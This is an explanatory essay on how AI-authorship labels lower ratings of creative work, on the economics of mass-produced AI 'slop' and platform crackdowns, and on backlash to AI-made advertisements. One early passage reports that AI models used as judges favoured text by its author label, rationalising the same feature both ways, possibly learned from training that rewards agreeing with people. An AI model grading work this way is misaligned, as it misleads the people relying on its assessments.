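The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same dull story about a man on a bus in 99 ways. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these exercises in English translation and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched the named style, such as "Cockney" or "science fiction". Some participants saw no author labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text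 appeared under Queneau's name. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's text about 48 times in 100 when it was correctly labelled and 62 times when it was labelled as Queneau's. Haverals and Martin report this difference as a bias of 13.7 percentage points. Swapping the labels therefore changed about 14 choices in 100, assuming that nobody turned against GPT-4's text when it was credited to Queneau. Honest labelling has a smaller effect, because most unlabelled work does not come with a false claim that Queneau wrote it. People chose GPT-4's text 7 or 8 fewer times in 100 with true labels than with no labels.

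The AI judges had a bias of 34.3 points, two and a half times as large as people's, and all 13 models were more biased than the average person. This matters because companies increasingly use AI models to grade writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias from human writing and from training that rewards them for agreeing with people, but did not test this.

The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some participants may have preferred a famous author to an unknown one, regardless of their views on AI. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in AI judges. Porter and Machery's poetry labels have the same problem, since they compare famous poets with "an AI program".

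Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, at first found no meaningful effect of the AI label on short stories. They then ran the largest set of experiments, 16 with 27,491 people, published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Most of these described the supposed human author only as "a participant in a prior study", so readers could not admire the author for past work. The AI label still lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

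Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, seem to contradict this. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write two stories of about 200 words and credited them to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. The 254 participants in the analysis rated creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend the story, and the label had no reliable effect on any of the four. The overall averages were 4.72 out of 7 for J. Taylor, 4.52 for Claude and 4.37 for no named author, and a simple penalty for AI would not put the anonymous version last.

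However, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a penalty of the size that Raj and colleagues report. A 6.2% fall from 4.72 is about 0.3 points, and reliably detecting that gap would have taken about 400 readers per label. Todasco and Cesare had about 80. Judging by the averages and spreads they give, the true difference between J. Taylor and Claude could plausibly be anything from 0.6 points in J. Taylor's favour to 0.2 in Claude's. Their result rules out a large penalty for very short fiction but is compatible with a small one or none.

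### Crediting favourite pictures to people

Most pictures online carry no trustworthy label, so people have to guess who made them. *Beauty Is Human* examines such guesses using a public test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and guessed which were human-made. The median score was 60%, not much better than chance. Participants then named their favourite.

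Of people judging their own favourite picture, 77% called it human-made, compared with 55% of other people judging the same pictures. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and for how human each picture looked to everyone else. It was positive for all 50 pictures and about the same whether or not the favourite was really human-made.

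Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of that group believed a person had made it. Overall, people with the lowest opinion of AI art were slightly more accurate on the test than those who loved it.

Nobody assigned labels in this test, so it cannot show what caused what. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may assume that a picture that moves them was made by a person. They may also just want to give consistent answers. Participants chose their favourites after judging who made each picture, which makes it more plausible that the belief came first. But the poetry data show the same link with the order reversed. Readers who had not been told the author rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, and each extra point for quality went with an 11.5-point higher chance of guessing "human".

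If people often guess who made a work from how much they enjoy it, the AI penalty will work differently outside the laboratory. AI-made pictures that people love will tend to avoid the penalty because viewers will credit them to a person, and human artists may receive it when viewers dislike their work. The evidence comes from readers of one blog, who probably care more about AI than most people, and from pictures chosen to be hard to identify as AI or human. The organiser left out AI images with obvious flaws, such as malformed hands.

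### Four proposed causes

Researchers have proposed that an AI label lowers ratings because people infer less effort, think nobody meant anything by the work, doubt that AI has the skill, or find that a creative machine threatens their idea of what is special about humans. To test whether one of these is a cause, an experiment has to change it and measure whether the drop in ratings changes. Most studies have changed only the label and then asked people about factors such as effort and meaning, so they show only that these beliefs correlate with ratings.

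The label changes how much effort people infer. Todasco and Cesare's readers typically thought that J. Taylor had spent 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent 6. In one of Horton and colleagues' experiments, the AI label lowered the estimated time spent on a painting from 36 hours to 18. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers who inferred more time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who thought Claude had written it, as the effort heuristic would predict.

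But Todasco and Cesare measured inferred effort without manipulating it. People may enjoy a story more because they think it took longer to write, or they may assume it took longer because they enjoyed it. Also, readers cut their estimate of the time by a factor of 23 but their rating by only 0.2 points. If effort mattered a great deal, the rating should have fallen more.

An experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, which Bellaiche and colleagues describe, comes closest to manipulating effort. Participants who watched robots physically making the art were less biased against it. Seeing effort may have reduced the bias, but a robot with a brush also looks more like a painter than a computer program does, so the experiment does not separate the effect of effort from that of a human appearance.

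The evidence for missing intention as a cause is similar. Raj and colleagues found that people thought a text less authentic when they believed AI had written it, and that this statistically accounted for much of the penalty. Such analyses test whether the gap between labels shrinks among readers who gave the same score for authenticity, but it shrinks when readers are matched on almost any rating. The *Online Appendix* reports that in one of their experiments, with 2,753 readers, authenticity, effort, emotional response, meaningfulness and humanness could each account for the whole penalty. They cannot all be the sole cause. Readers who were disappointed by a story probably marked it down on every question.

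Researchers can vary perceived intention by saying that a person used AI as a tool, since that person presumably meant something. Raj and colleagues tried this with about 1,800 readers, who penalised the writing about as much as writing credited to AI alone. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, a painting credited to an artist working with AI scored between one labelled as human-made and one labelled as AI-made. Mentioning a person's involvement therefore improved ratings of paintings but not stories, and in both cases it may have changed people's beliefs about effort and skill as well as intention.

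The evidence for the idea of threatened human uniqueness comes mainly from differences between people. *Beauty Is Human* cites an experiment in which the AI label lowered perceived creativity and awe, especially among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Todasco and Cesare found that the AI label made people who disliked AI less willing to recommend a story, but not people who liked AI. However, Horton and colleagues found the penalty regardless of people's attitudes to AI, and people who dislike AI may have reasons other than feeling threatened.

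If people penalize AI work because they feel threatened, making the AI seem more human should increase the penalty. Raj and colleagues gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, and the penalty increased in an experiment with 864 readers. An earlier experiment with twice as many readers humanized the AI less and found no such effect. These studies also don't show that people fear for their jobs. *Eyes can tell*, a 2023 eye-tracking study of AI art, notes that its participants were not artists and that it did not test fear as a cause.

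Doubts about AI's skill are a plausible explanation for the penalty because the label has some of its largest effects on ratings of skill. Raj and colleagues tested this explanation by having some of their 1,526 participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, while others read about its reasoning abilities or about quantum computers. The article on emotion did not reduce the penalty, although the researchers had checked beforehand that it raised people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities. Unless one article is too weak a treatment, readers are not marking AI down mainly because they underestimate it.

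Inferred effort and missing intention fit the results best, but no experiment has changed either one alone. An experiment could do this by giving all participants the same AI label, then telling some that the writer typed one line and accepted the first result, and others that the writer spent a month revising it.

### Prejudice or reasonable inference

Someone who rates a story lower because its label names Claude instead of J. Taylor can look simply prejudiced, because the same words must be equally creative whoever wrote them.

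The AI judges in Haverals and Martin's study had to explain their choices, and they often cited the same feature of a text both for and against it. In the Cockney exercise, one model saw the true labels and praised the translator's phonetic spelling as a deep commitment to the accent, while another saw swapped labels and called the translator's version "nearly incomprehensible". The models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time with true labels and 90% with swapped ones. The human participants' choices on this exercise moved by only 12 points. They did not have to give reasons, so nobody knows whether they would also have cited the same feature for and against a text.

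The best defence of human raters is that the label contains information, and that many of the questions are about more than the words or the paint. A viewer judging how much skill a picture shows, or how profound it is, can reasonably consider how it was made. An AI-made picture may also be worth less money because anybody can get a similar one in a minute. This would explain why Bellaiche and colleagues found that the AI label lowered ratings of worth and profundity much more than ratings of liking and beauty.

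Horton and colleagues also asked how bright and how colourful the pictures were, which the label should not affect. People who saw both labels rated AI-labelled pictures as 0.08 points less bright and 0.12 points less colourful, a difference that is hard to defend as an inference from the label. These differences disappeared in an experiment where each participant saw pictures with only one kind of label or none, while the differences in ratings of skill and expense remained. So there is some plain bias, but it is small and seems to require a direct comparison between the labels.

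Even when people are asked only about quality, they may infer something from the label, because most are not certain of their own taste. Suppose a reader has found that human stories usually deserve a 5 and AI stories a 3, and a new story strikes her as a 5. If she trusts her impression completely, she gives it a 5 whatever the label. If she gives her impression nine-tenths of the weight and past experience the other tenth, an AI label lowers her rating to 4.8. That 0.2-point drop matches the gap Todasco and Cesare found, so a small penalty need not reflect much prejudice. Her past experience may be a poor guide, though, because AI models have improved quickly enough for an opinion formed in 2023 to be badly out of date.

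On this account, the label should matter less when people can check the quality for themselves. One of Queneau's exercises has to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. Only 18% of people chose this faulty version when it was labeled as Queneau's, compared with 39% when it was labeled as GPT-4's. The AI judges showed the opposite pattern, choosing it 64% of the time under the human label and 29% under the true one. The human result is only suggestive, because each group had just over 30 people.

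The evidence suggests that both inference and prejudice contribute to the penalty. Inference seems to explain more of the penalty for skill, depth and price, while prejudice seems a better explanation when the label changes how people see the work itself. The usual rating questions cannot measure the two separately. A better test would pay readers for accurately predicting how a group who saw no label had rated the story. Readers who still marked down the AI-labelled version would lose money, and could not defend the lower score as a judgment about effort or meaning.

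### Ratings, guesses and purchases

Participants may sometimes guess what an experiment is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. This is easiest when they see both labels, and some of the differences that Horton and colleagues found that way disappeared when participants saw only one. But guessing cannot explain all the results. In the 2024 experiment on news, travel, health and jokes, every participant saw all three labels, yet the effects were tiny. Raj and colleagues found a penalty even though most of their readers saw a single text with a single label.

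These experiments are also brief. People read a poem or a couple of hundred words, or look at a picture, and rate it immediately, so the results don't show how a label affects someone who lives with a painting or spends a week reading a novel. The label could matter more to the novel's reader if they keep wondering whether anyone meant what they are reading, or less if the plot absorbs them. Participants are also paid a couple of dollars to finish, whereas an ordinary reader who sees an AI label may not start. On the other hand, 14% of Todasco and Cesare's original 300 participants could not correctly say who the label had named, although it came just before a very short story. Readers with other things on their minds would probably notice it less.

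Ratings may not predict what people will pay for, because raters give up nothing. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested this with 654 Americans. Everyone read the start of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it was AI-made. The story broke off in the middle, and participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the end, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers then drew a price at random and held people to their answers, so participants had no reason to exaggerate.

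The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who credited Brown would give the higher rating about 58 times in 100. But both groups offered about 18 cents, differing by only a fifth of a cent, and they barely differed in how much work they offered or how long they spent reading. After making their offers, 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them explained that it was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds that they cared about writers' livelihoods. Even among these participants, the label made no reliable difference to the offers.

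The experiment shows that the label did not have a large effect on what people would pay to finish the story, but it does not quite show that the penalty disappears when money is at stake. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so the lower ratings in the AI group should have reduced offers by only about 1.3 cents, a difference the experiment could easily have missed.

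Participants had also already read half of the story, and their wish to know how it ended may have outweighed any objection to its author. Someone in a bookshop hasn't started reading and has many other books to choose from. Abel and Johnson add that their participants chose in private, whereas some people may pay extra for human work partly to be seen doing so.

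## Mass-produced content and the word "slop", 2024

In 2024, social media users were seeing large numbers of AI-made pictures from strangers without having asked for them, and many began to call them slop. AI slop is AI-made content produced cheaply and in bulk, with little regard for its quality or whether anyone wants it. Participants in experiments on the AI penalty, by contrast, agree to look at a few pictures or stories.

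### From pig food to word of the year

According to DW, "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste for pigs in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other entertainment that they found lazy and all alike. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) recounts that these users began applying the word to AI pictures once image generators came out.

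Journalists were using the word this way by January 2024, when a Rolling Stone writer mocked "synthetic information" as a fancy term for "AI-generated slop". O'Toole (2024) collected this and other early examples in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In one example, from May, the Twitter user @deepfates predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as a term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

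That week, the programmer Simon Willison took up the idea in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024), applying the word to anything "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison is an enthusiastic user of AI and did not think everything made with it was slop, but he thought it rude to give other people AI output that one has not checked. His example was a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see sight. He told the Guardian that before people had the word "spam", not everyone understood that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour, and he hoped the word "slop" would help people see that sharing unreviewed AI content is bad behaviour too (Willison, 2024).

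"Slop" lost to "brain rot" for Oxford's 2024 word of the year (Willison, 2025). Merriam-Webster and The Economist both chose "slop" for 2025, according to Axios' *"Slop" to the top* (2025). Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence".

Merriam-Webster left out Willison's condition that nobody asked for the content. If a father asks a chatbot for a bedtime story about his daughter's hamster and gets a dull one, the story is low-quality AI content, but Willison would not call it slop because the father requested it. An accurate AI-written article that its publisher never read, and that turns up when someone searches for something else, is slop by Willison's test but might not be by Merriam-Webster's.

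People who call an email spam object to its being sent, however carefully it was written. Calling an article slop is also a complaint that nobody took care over it, and readers can make that complaint about a publisher they chose to read. The Chicago Sun-Times's 2025 summer reading list, which recommended books that did not exist, could fairly be called slop, though nobody would have called the newspaper a spammer. Willison distinguished the two complaints and proposed "slom" for spam made with AI.

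### How people make money from slop

*How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 71,000 followers. At least 43 of the Pages posted images of houses or cabins, 25 posted images of children and 10 posted images of Jesus. The Pages often used captions that appealed for sympathy or praise, such as "This is my first cake". One picture showed Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, above the words "Made it with my own hands!" The post drew 209,000 reactions, comments and shares.

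Operators in countries such as India, Vietnam and Indonesia used tools like Microsoft's AI Image Creator to post dozens of pictures a day, according to Gizmodo, and tried to spread them over as many accounts as possible. A new account has no audience, so some operators stole or repurposed old ones. DiResta and Goldstein found that 46 of the Pages they studied had changed names. One had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers, whose booking agent said someone had hacked the Page. The new owner renamed it "Life Nature" in late December 2023, and it gained over 300,000 followers in a week. Growth that fast suggests many of the followers were fake.

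Followers also mattered less than before, because Facebook was recommending more posts from Pages that people did not follow. Such posts made up 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 and 24% in the third quarter of 2023. That quarter, an AI-made picture of a kitchen, with slightly misshapen knobs on the stove, got 40 million views. DiResta and Goldstein suspected that Facebook's ranking system favoured such pictures because people reacted to them. They selected Pages that posted AI images, so their study does not show how much of Facebook was AI-made at the time.

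Operators then turned the attention into money. Some put a link in the first comment to a website full of advertisements. Others pretended to sell the pictured item or tried to get personal details from people who had admired it. Platforms also paid directly. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, by the technology news site 404 Media, reported that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for such pictures. Twitter's revenue-sharing scheme had a similar effect, according to Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop*.

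The methods are still in use. 404 Media's *AI Slop* collection includes a November 2025 story about people abroad who earned money by posting about American politics, and a July 2026 story about a company that used AI-made content to market supplements through TikTok Shop. The company's advice for selling to a 50-year-old was to "make your avatar 50 years old".

### What one picture costs and earns

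404 Media quoted Gyan Abhishek, an Indian YouTuber who teaches this business, discussing a picture of a starving old man covered in insects. He said that the picture had got 700 likes within two to four hours and that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes. He concluded that it must have earned $100, though at that rate it would have earned $70.

Suppose someone posts 30 pictures a day and spends two minutes on each. One picture gets 700 likes and earns $70, and the other 29 earn nothing. That is $70 for an hour's work, or an average of $2.33 a picture. Paying an illustrator $50 for each picture would have cost $1,500 and earned the same $70.

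Suppose instead that she spends the whole hour on one picture, and that this doubles its chance of success from 1 in 30 to 1 in 15. She can expect $4.67 for the hour. Even if the extra care made success certain, she would earn only the same $70 she gets by being careless. Care loses people in this business money, so they can be careless without being indifferent by nature. Generative AI is one cause, because it made the 29 failures nearly free to produce. Another is payment based on likes, regardless of the harm the failures do to everyone else.

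Abhishek had a reason to make the business sound lucrative, and one success a day is an assumption. According to Slashdot's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, rates varied, but 404 Media verified that people whose posts regularly went viral could earn significant sums.

The sums for video can be much larger. Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*, reports that the video-editing company Kapwing surveyed 15,000 leading YouTube channels, the top 100 in each country. Kapwing found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos and estimated that together they earned about $117 million a year. That averages about $420,000 per channel, but the survey left out channels that tried the same thing and didn't reach the top 100.

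### Three features of slop

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will find a formal boundary between slop and everything else, but they propose three features that most slop shares. The first is superficial competence, meaning that it looks as if it took skill but has little substance, craft or intention to communicate behind it. The second is asymmetric effort, meaning that it took far less work to make than it would have without AI. The third is that it can be mass-produced and is suited to online distribution to a very large audience.

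The crab Jesus has all three. An artist would need considerable skill to paint it, but the caption makes no sense and nobody made anything with their own hands. The picture presumably took one short prompt. Other Pages were posting their own pictures of Jesus, often with the same captions.

Jason Allen's prize-winning picture from the Colorado State Fair is a harder case. Allen and his critics disagree about whether there is any substance behind its surface. The 80 hours he reported may still be fewer than a painter would need, and Kommers and colleagues allow that a person can work hard at getting slop right. But he entered the picture in a local competition, which was unlikely to reach a mass audience. It seems wrong to call it slop, though someone who sees no substance in it could say that it has two of the three features.

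Much therefore depends on superficial competence, which people judge partly by taste. The list also omits whether anyone wanted the content. The father's hamster story reads smoothly, took him ten seconds, and came from a program that could write a million more. It has all three features, but the only person it might have harmed is his daughter.

### What Reddit users object to

Li and Banks instead approached the definition by studying how people use the word. They collected 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted them into four themes. Each could count under more than one theme.

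| Theme | Posts and comments | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional defects | 305 | Merged bodies, cruelty, senseless plots, false facts, lack of a human maker |
| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | Flooded feeds, fake engagement, recommendations they could not turn off |
| User resistance | 103 | Blaming creators and executives, blocking, reporting, quitting |
| Entertainment outcomes | 80 | Enjoyment, and nostalgia for an older internet |

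The most common complaints were about bad visuals, which came up in 108 posts and comments, and immoral content, which came up in 92 and often involved cruelty to animals. Only 35, or about 7%, objected that the content did not come from a person. When someone shared an AI picture in support of transgender children, one user replied "Good message bad execution", and another wanted a human artist to redraw it.

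This 7% probably understates how many people care about origin. Someone who writes "AI slop" has already mentioned the origin and may see no need to complain about it separately. Better tools will remove many of the merged bodies and misspelt signs, as Li and Banks acknowledge, but the objection that no human made the picture will still apply to a flawless one.

Li and Banks also describe an unease they call the "uncanny of provenance". They extend the older idea of the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a face or figure that looks almost human, to content whose maker people cannot determine. A viewer may not know whether somebody worked on a video for a week or typed a one-line prompt. Li and Banks based this on their interpretation of what people wrote and did not measure unease. Some of the remarks could come from ordinary annoyance at being fooled.

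Enjoyment came up in 68 posts and comments, about 13% of the total. One person said they "ironically" never skipped these videos, and others found the cats cute. Another person most liked the "insane disaster" kind, such as a clip of people falling from a cliffside thrill ride. A few creators objected to the word "slop", saying it erased the work they had put into combining AI material with their own.

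The researchers searched for an insult, so they will have missed most people who like such videos. The true share who enjoy slop could easily be higher than 13%. One short film about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one has had 186.5 million views, few of which can have come from disgusted Reddit users. Also, only one researcher did the initial sorting, although a second reviewed it.

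### Unmet demand and unwanted pictures

Merriam-Webster wrote of slop that "people found it annoying, and people ate it up" (quoted in Ranara, 2025, *'Slop' is Merriam-Webster's 2025 Word of the Year*). Kommers and colleagues defend slop by appealing to that demand, arguing that people want more content than humans can supply because many tastes are too rare for content that serves them to cover its cost. If a video costs $2,000 to make and earns one cent a view, it needs 200,000 views to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1, it needs 100. A few dozen people with an unusual hobby can then have videos about it, and someone can have a picture of himself walking on the moon to express how he feels.

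They also point out that critics have often misjudged popular art. In 1939 Clement Greenberg dismissed commercial culture as kitsch, a formulaic imitation of real art. He named Tin Pan Alley songs and the illustrator Norman Rockwell as examples. People now call those songs the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum.

The argument about rare tastes works well for content that people ask for or seek out. It is much weaker for the crab Jesus, which Facebook showed to far more people than the few who might have a taste for it. Kommers and colleagues ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value. One answer is that the business can still make money when 29 of the 30 pictures please nobody. Rockwell's museum shows that a critic can be wrong about kitsch, but some of what Greenberg disliked may have deserved it.

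The main reply to the defence is that the volume of content burdens people who did not choose to see it. The kitchen picture on Facebook had 40 million views and about 1.9 million interactions, so roughly 38 million views produced no reaction. If each lasted two seconds, together they took about 21,000 hours. Some of those viewers no doubt liked the kitchen and said nothing. The rest each lost a little time, and that loss did not fall on the person who posted the picture.

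Slop is harder to avoid than Rockwell's work, which people could escape by buying a different magazine. Some of the Reddit users in Li and Banks' study had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, but the slop came back. One was thinking of returning to cable television. Another option is to read or post less. Complaining can bring more slop, because a ranking system may count an angry comment as interest.

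The defence and the reply are compatible. If people could reliably turn slop off, those who love the ginger cat could keep seeing him without affecting anyone else. So the dispute is largely about what platforms recommend to whom.

### Platforms pay for slop, then restrict it

For several years platforms mostly encouraged mass-produced AI content. Slashdot reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, had told 404 Media its bonus programme was working as intended if posts followed the rules and the engagement was genuine. TikTok paid creators largely by how widely their videos spread. According to 404 Media, YouTube built a video generator into Shorts, its short-video service, and LinkedIn, the professional networking site, put an AI writing assistant into the button for making a post.

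In an early response, Meta announced in 2024 that it would label the AI images it could detect, though DiResta and Goldstein found few labels at the time. TikTok, YouTube and Meta have since adopted labels for AI content, but require disclosure only when something looks realistic enough to deceive. For example, YouTube exempts a video of a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. A cartoon cat would also need no label under these rules, and a label would not keep it out of people's feeds.

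In 2026 several companies went further and restricted payment or recommendation. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that YouTube had closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them. People who make their own videos but never show their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. In July YouTube clarified that channels could not earn advertising money if they posted large numbers of repetitive, low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, or ones in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026). *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 6 December that YouTube had also stopped paying for AI-generated music.

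These payment rules target the business itself. In the example of the 30 pictures, labelling them would not take away the $70, but refusing to pay for them would. Operators can still earn from links and fake sales, but they need the platform to keep recommending their posts. On 31 July, Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Snapchat made an exception for videos that people had edited or enhanced with its own AI tools.

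Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, lists Meta among the companies that limit, label or demote fully AI-made content. But in July 2026 Meta released new image and video generators, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its services.

### LinkedIn's slop button

LinkedIn had an unusually large problem with AI-generated posts, according to Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. Pangram classed 40% of the site's long posts and 30% of its short ones as entirely AI-generated. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reported that LinkedIn disputed such estimates. In May 2026 LinkedIn began acting against generic AI posts, automated commenting and attention-seeking videos. On 30 July it added a button that lets members report that a post "seems like AI slop", and it withdrew its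 own tool for rewriting posts with AI.

LinkedIn did not want to ban AI, since many members use it to tidy up their own ideas. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that slop was hard to define and that the reports would help the company adjust its filters. An engineer might spend a week finding a fault and then have a chatbot turn her notes into paragraphs, and her post may read exactly like one that nobody thought about. Members who report a post can judge only how it reads, so the filters may come to penalize a style as well as a lack of care.

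According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and Srinivasan said that views of what LinkedIn classed as slop had fallen 40% in a few weeks. The clicks show that many people were annoyed enough to report a post, although a million is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users.

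The 40% figure is the best available evidence that any of these measures worked, but it has obvious weaknesses. LinkedIn decided what counted as slop, was adjusting its filters at the time, and published no outside check. Measured views could also have fallen because operators had learned to write posts that the filters missed. The company had stepped up its blocking of automated accounts in the same period, so the button may have contributed little to the drop. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* asked why its columnist's feed was still full of slop. Even if the figure is right, a member who used to see ten such posts a day would still see six.

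## Customers object to AI in advertisements, games and music, 2024–2025

Unlike the stranger who posts a crab Jesus, a well-known company has a reputation to protect, and people who dislike what it makes with AI can stop buying from it. Several companies learned in 2024 and 2025 how many people would complain, but it is harder to find out how many of those people stopped buying.

### Coca-Cola's Christmas trucks

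In November 2024 Coca-Cola used generative AI to remake its 1995 Christmas advertisement, "Holidays Are Coming". In small text near the start, the company said it had created the ad with "Real Magic AI". MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad* called this notice easy to miss, but many people still learned that AI had been used. YouTube comments were largely negative, and a popular one called the ad "the most soulless commercial possible". Coca-Cola hid the comments but did not withdraw the ad. In a statement quoted by West Virginia University (2024), the company described the films as a collaboration between "human storytellers" and generative AI.

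Coca-Cola released another AI-made ad a year later, this time with animals watching the lorries. The Grocer reported that the new ad also had an on-screen AI label. Coca-Cola's *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025) promoted the technology openly and noted that real artists had performed the music. People complained again. Pratik Thakar, the company's head of generative AI, replied that critics had disliked the craftsmanship in 2024 and that it was now "ten times better". He thought it was worth continuing if most consumers liked the result.

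In 2026 Coca-Cola moved away from AI-generated holiday advertisements in the United States. Its new "Enjoy Joy" commercials show family and friends at seasonal activities, according to *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026). The backlash probably contributed to the change, but this is unconfirmed because the company's announcement, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), did not mention AI. Its advertising in Britain still featured the AI-generated lorries that Christmas.

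### McDonald's Netherlands withdraws an ad

On 6 December 2025 McDonald's Netherlands released a 45-second ad made from AI-generated clips. It showed Christmas going wrong, called it "the most terrible time of the year" and suggested that people would be better off at McDonald's. Viewers thought the characters looked creepy and the editing was poor. Others objected to how it was made, including an Instagram user quoted by GMX, who complained that there were "no actors, no camera team". McDonald's took the ad down after three days, according to The New Daily's *McDonald’s drops ‘creepy’ AI Christmas ad after viewer backlash* (2025).

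McDonald's gave more than one explanation for withdrawing its AI Christmas ad. In a statement in BNN Bloomberg (2025), it addressed the ad's message and conceded that for many guests Christmas is "the most wonderful time of the year". In another statement, in afaqs!'s *After Coca-Cola, McDonald’s faces backlash, withdraws AI Christmas ad*, it called the episode "an important learning as we explore the effective use of AI". An ad with real actors that called Christmas terrible might have annoyed people too, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence of objections to AI than it first appears.

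### "We hardly slept"

Melanie Bridge, chief executive of The Sweetshop, the production company behind the ad, defended it mainly by describing how hard her team had worked. She wrote on LinkedIn, in a post she later deleted, that they "hardly slept" for seven weeks and made "thousands of takes". eWeek's *McDonald’s Pulls ‘Creepy’ AI Christmas Ad After Backlash* quotes her as adding, "This wasn't an AI trick. It was a film." In the AFP story *Not lovin' it*, she said that ten people had worked full-time for five weeks, and that this took far more hours than a traditional shoot.

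Ten people working 40 hours a week for five weeks would put in 2,000 hours, or about 44 hours for each second of the ad. Bridge evidently expected this much work to improve people's opinion of the ad, as the effort heuristic would predict. She could have argued that effort doesn't matter if the ad is good. Instead, by insisting on the hours, she denied taking a shortcut and accepted that people could fairly have complained if she had.

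Emlyn Davies, who works for another production company, replied that ten people was very few compared with a live-action shoot, and asked about the actors and choir who would have been in one. So both thought that human work counts in an ad's favour, but they disagreed about how much there had been and whose it should have been. This was one argument between people who make films for a living, and other viewers may care less.

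The defence also gave viewers reason to ask why anyone used AI if it took longer than filming. People rely on effort as a clue to quality mostly when they can't judge quality themselves, but these viewers had seen the ad and disliked it. Hearing that it took seven sleepless weeks might only lower their opinion of the people who made it.

Coca-Cola also advertised its labour, in a making-of video presented by two AI-generated voices. The Grocer reported that the voices credited five AI specialists with making more than 70,000 clips in 30 days and carefully refining them. That is about 467 clips per specialist per day, or 77 seconds per clip in a ten-hour day. This is too little time for careful refinement, so the team must have discarded most of the clips after a glance. The 70,000 figure mostly measures the program's work. Bridge's thousands of takes have the same problem, which may be why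 such figures persuade so few people.

### Duolingo's memo

On 28 April 2025 Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, announced that the company would be "AI-first". According to Customer Experience Dive, Duolingo would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and a team could hire more people only if it could not automate more of its work. Von Ahn said he would rather move quickly and "take occasional small hits on quality" than miss the opportunity.

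Users said on social media that they would boycott Duolingo or were deleting the app. Braun (2025) reported in *Duolingo’s CEO outlined his plan to become an ‘AI-first’ company* that von Ahn had not expected this. The company kept using AI but dropped one of the memo's policies. Fortune (2026) reported the following April that Duolingo no longer assessed employees on how much they used AI, after some of them had questioned the idea.

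People learned far more from the memo than they would have from an on-screen label. In it, the company said it would tolerate somewhat worse work as a result of replacing contractors with software. Most companies that make this change do not publish such a statement.

### A band and a prize-winning game

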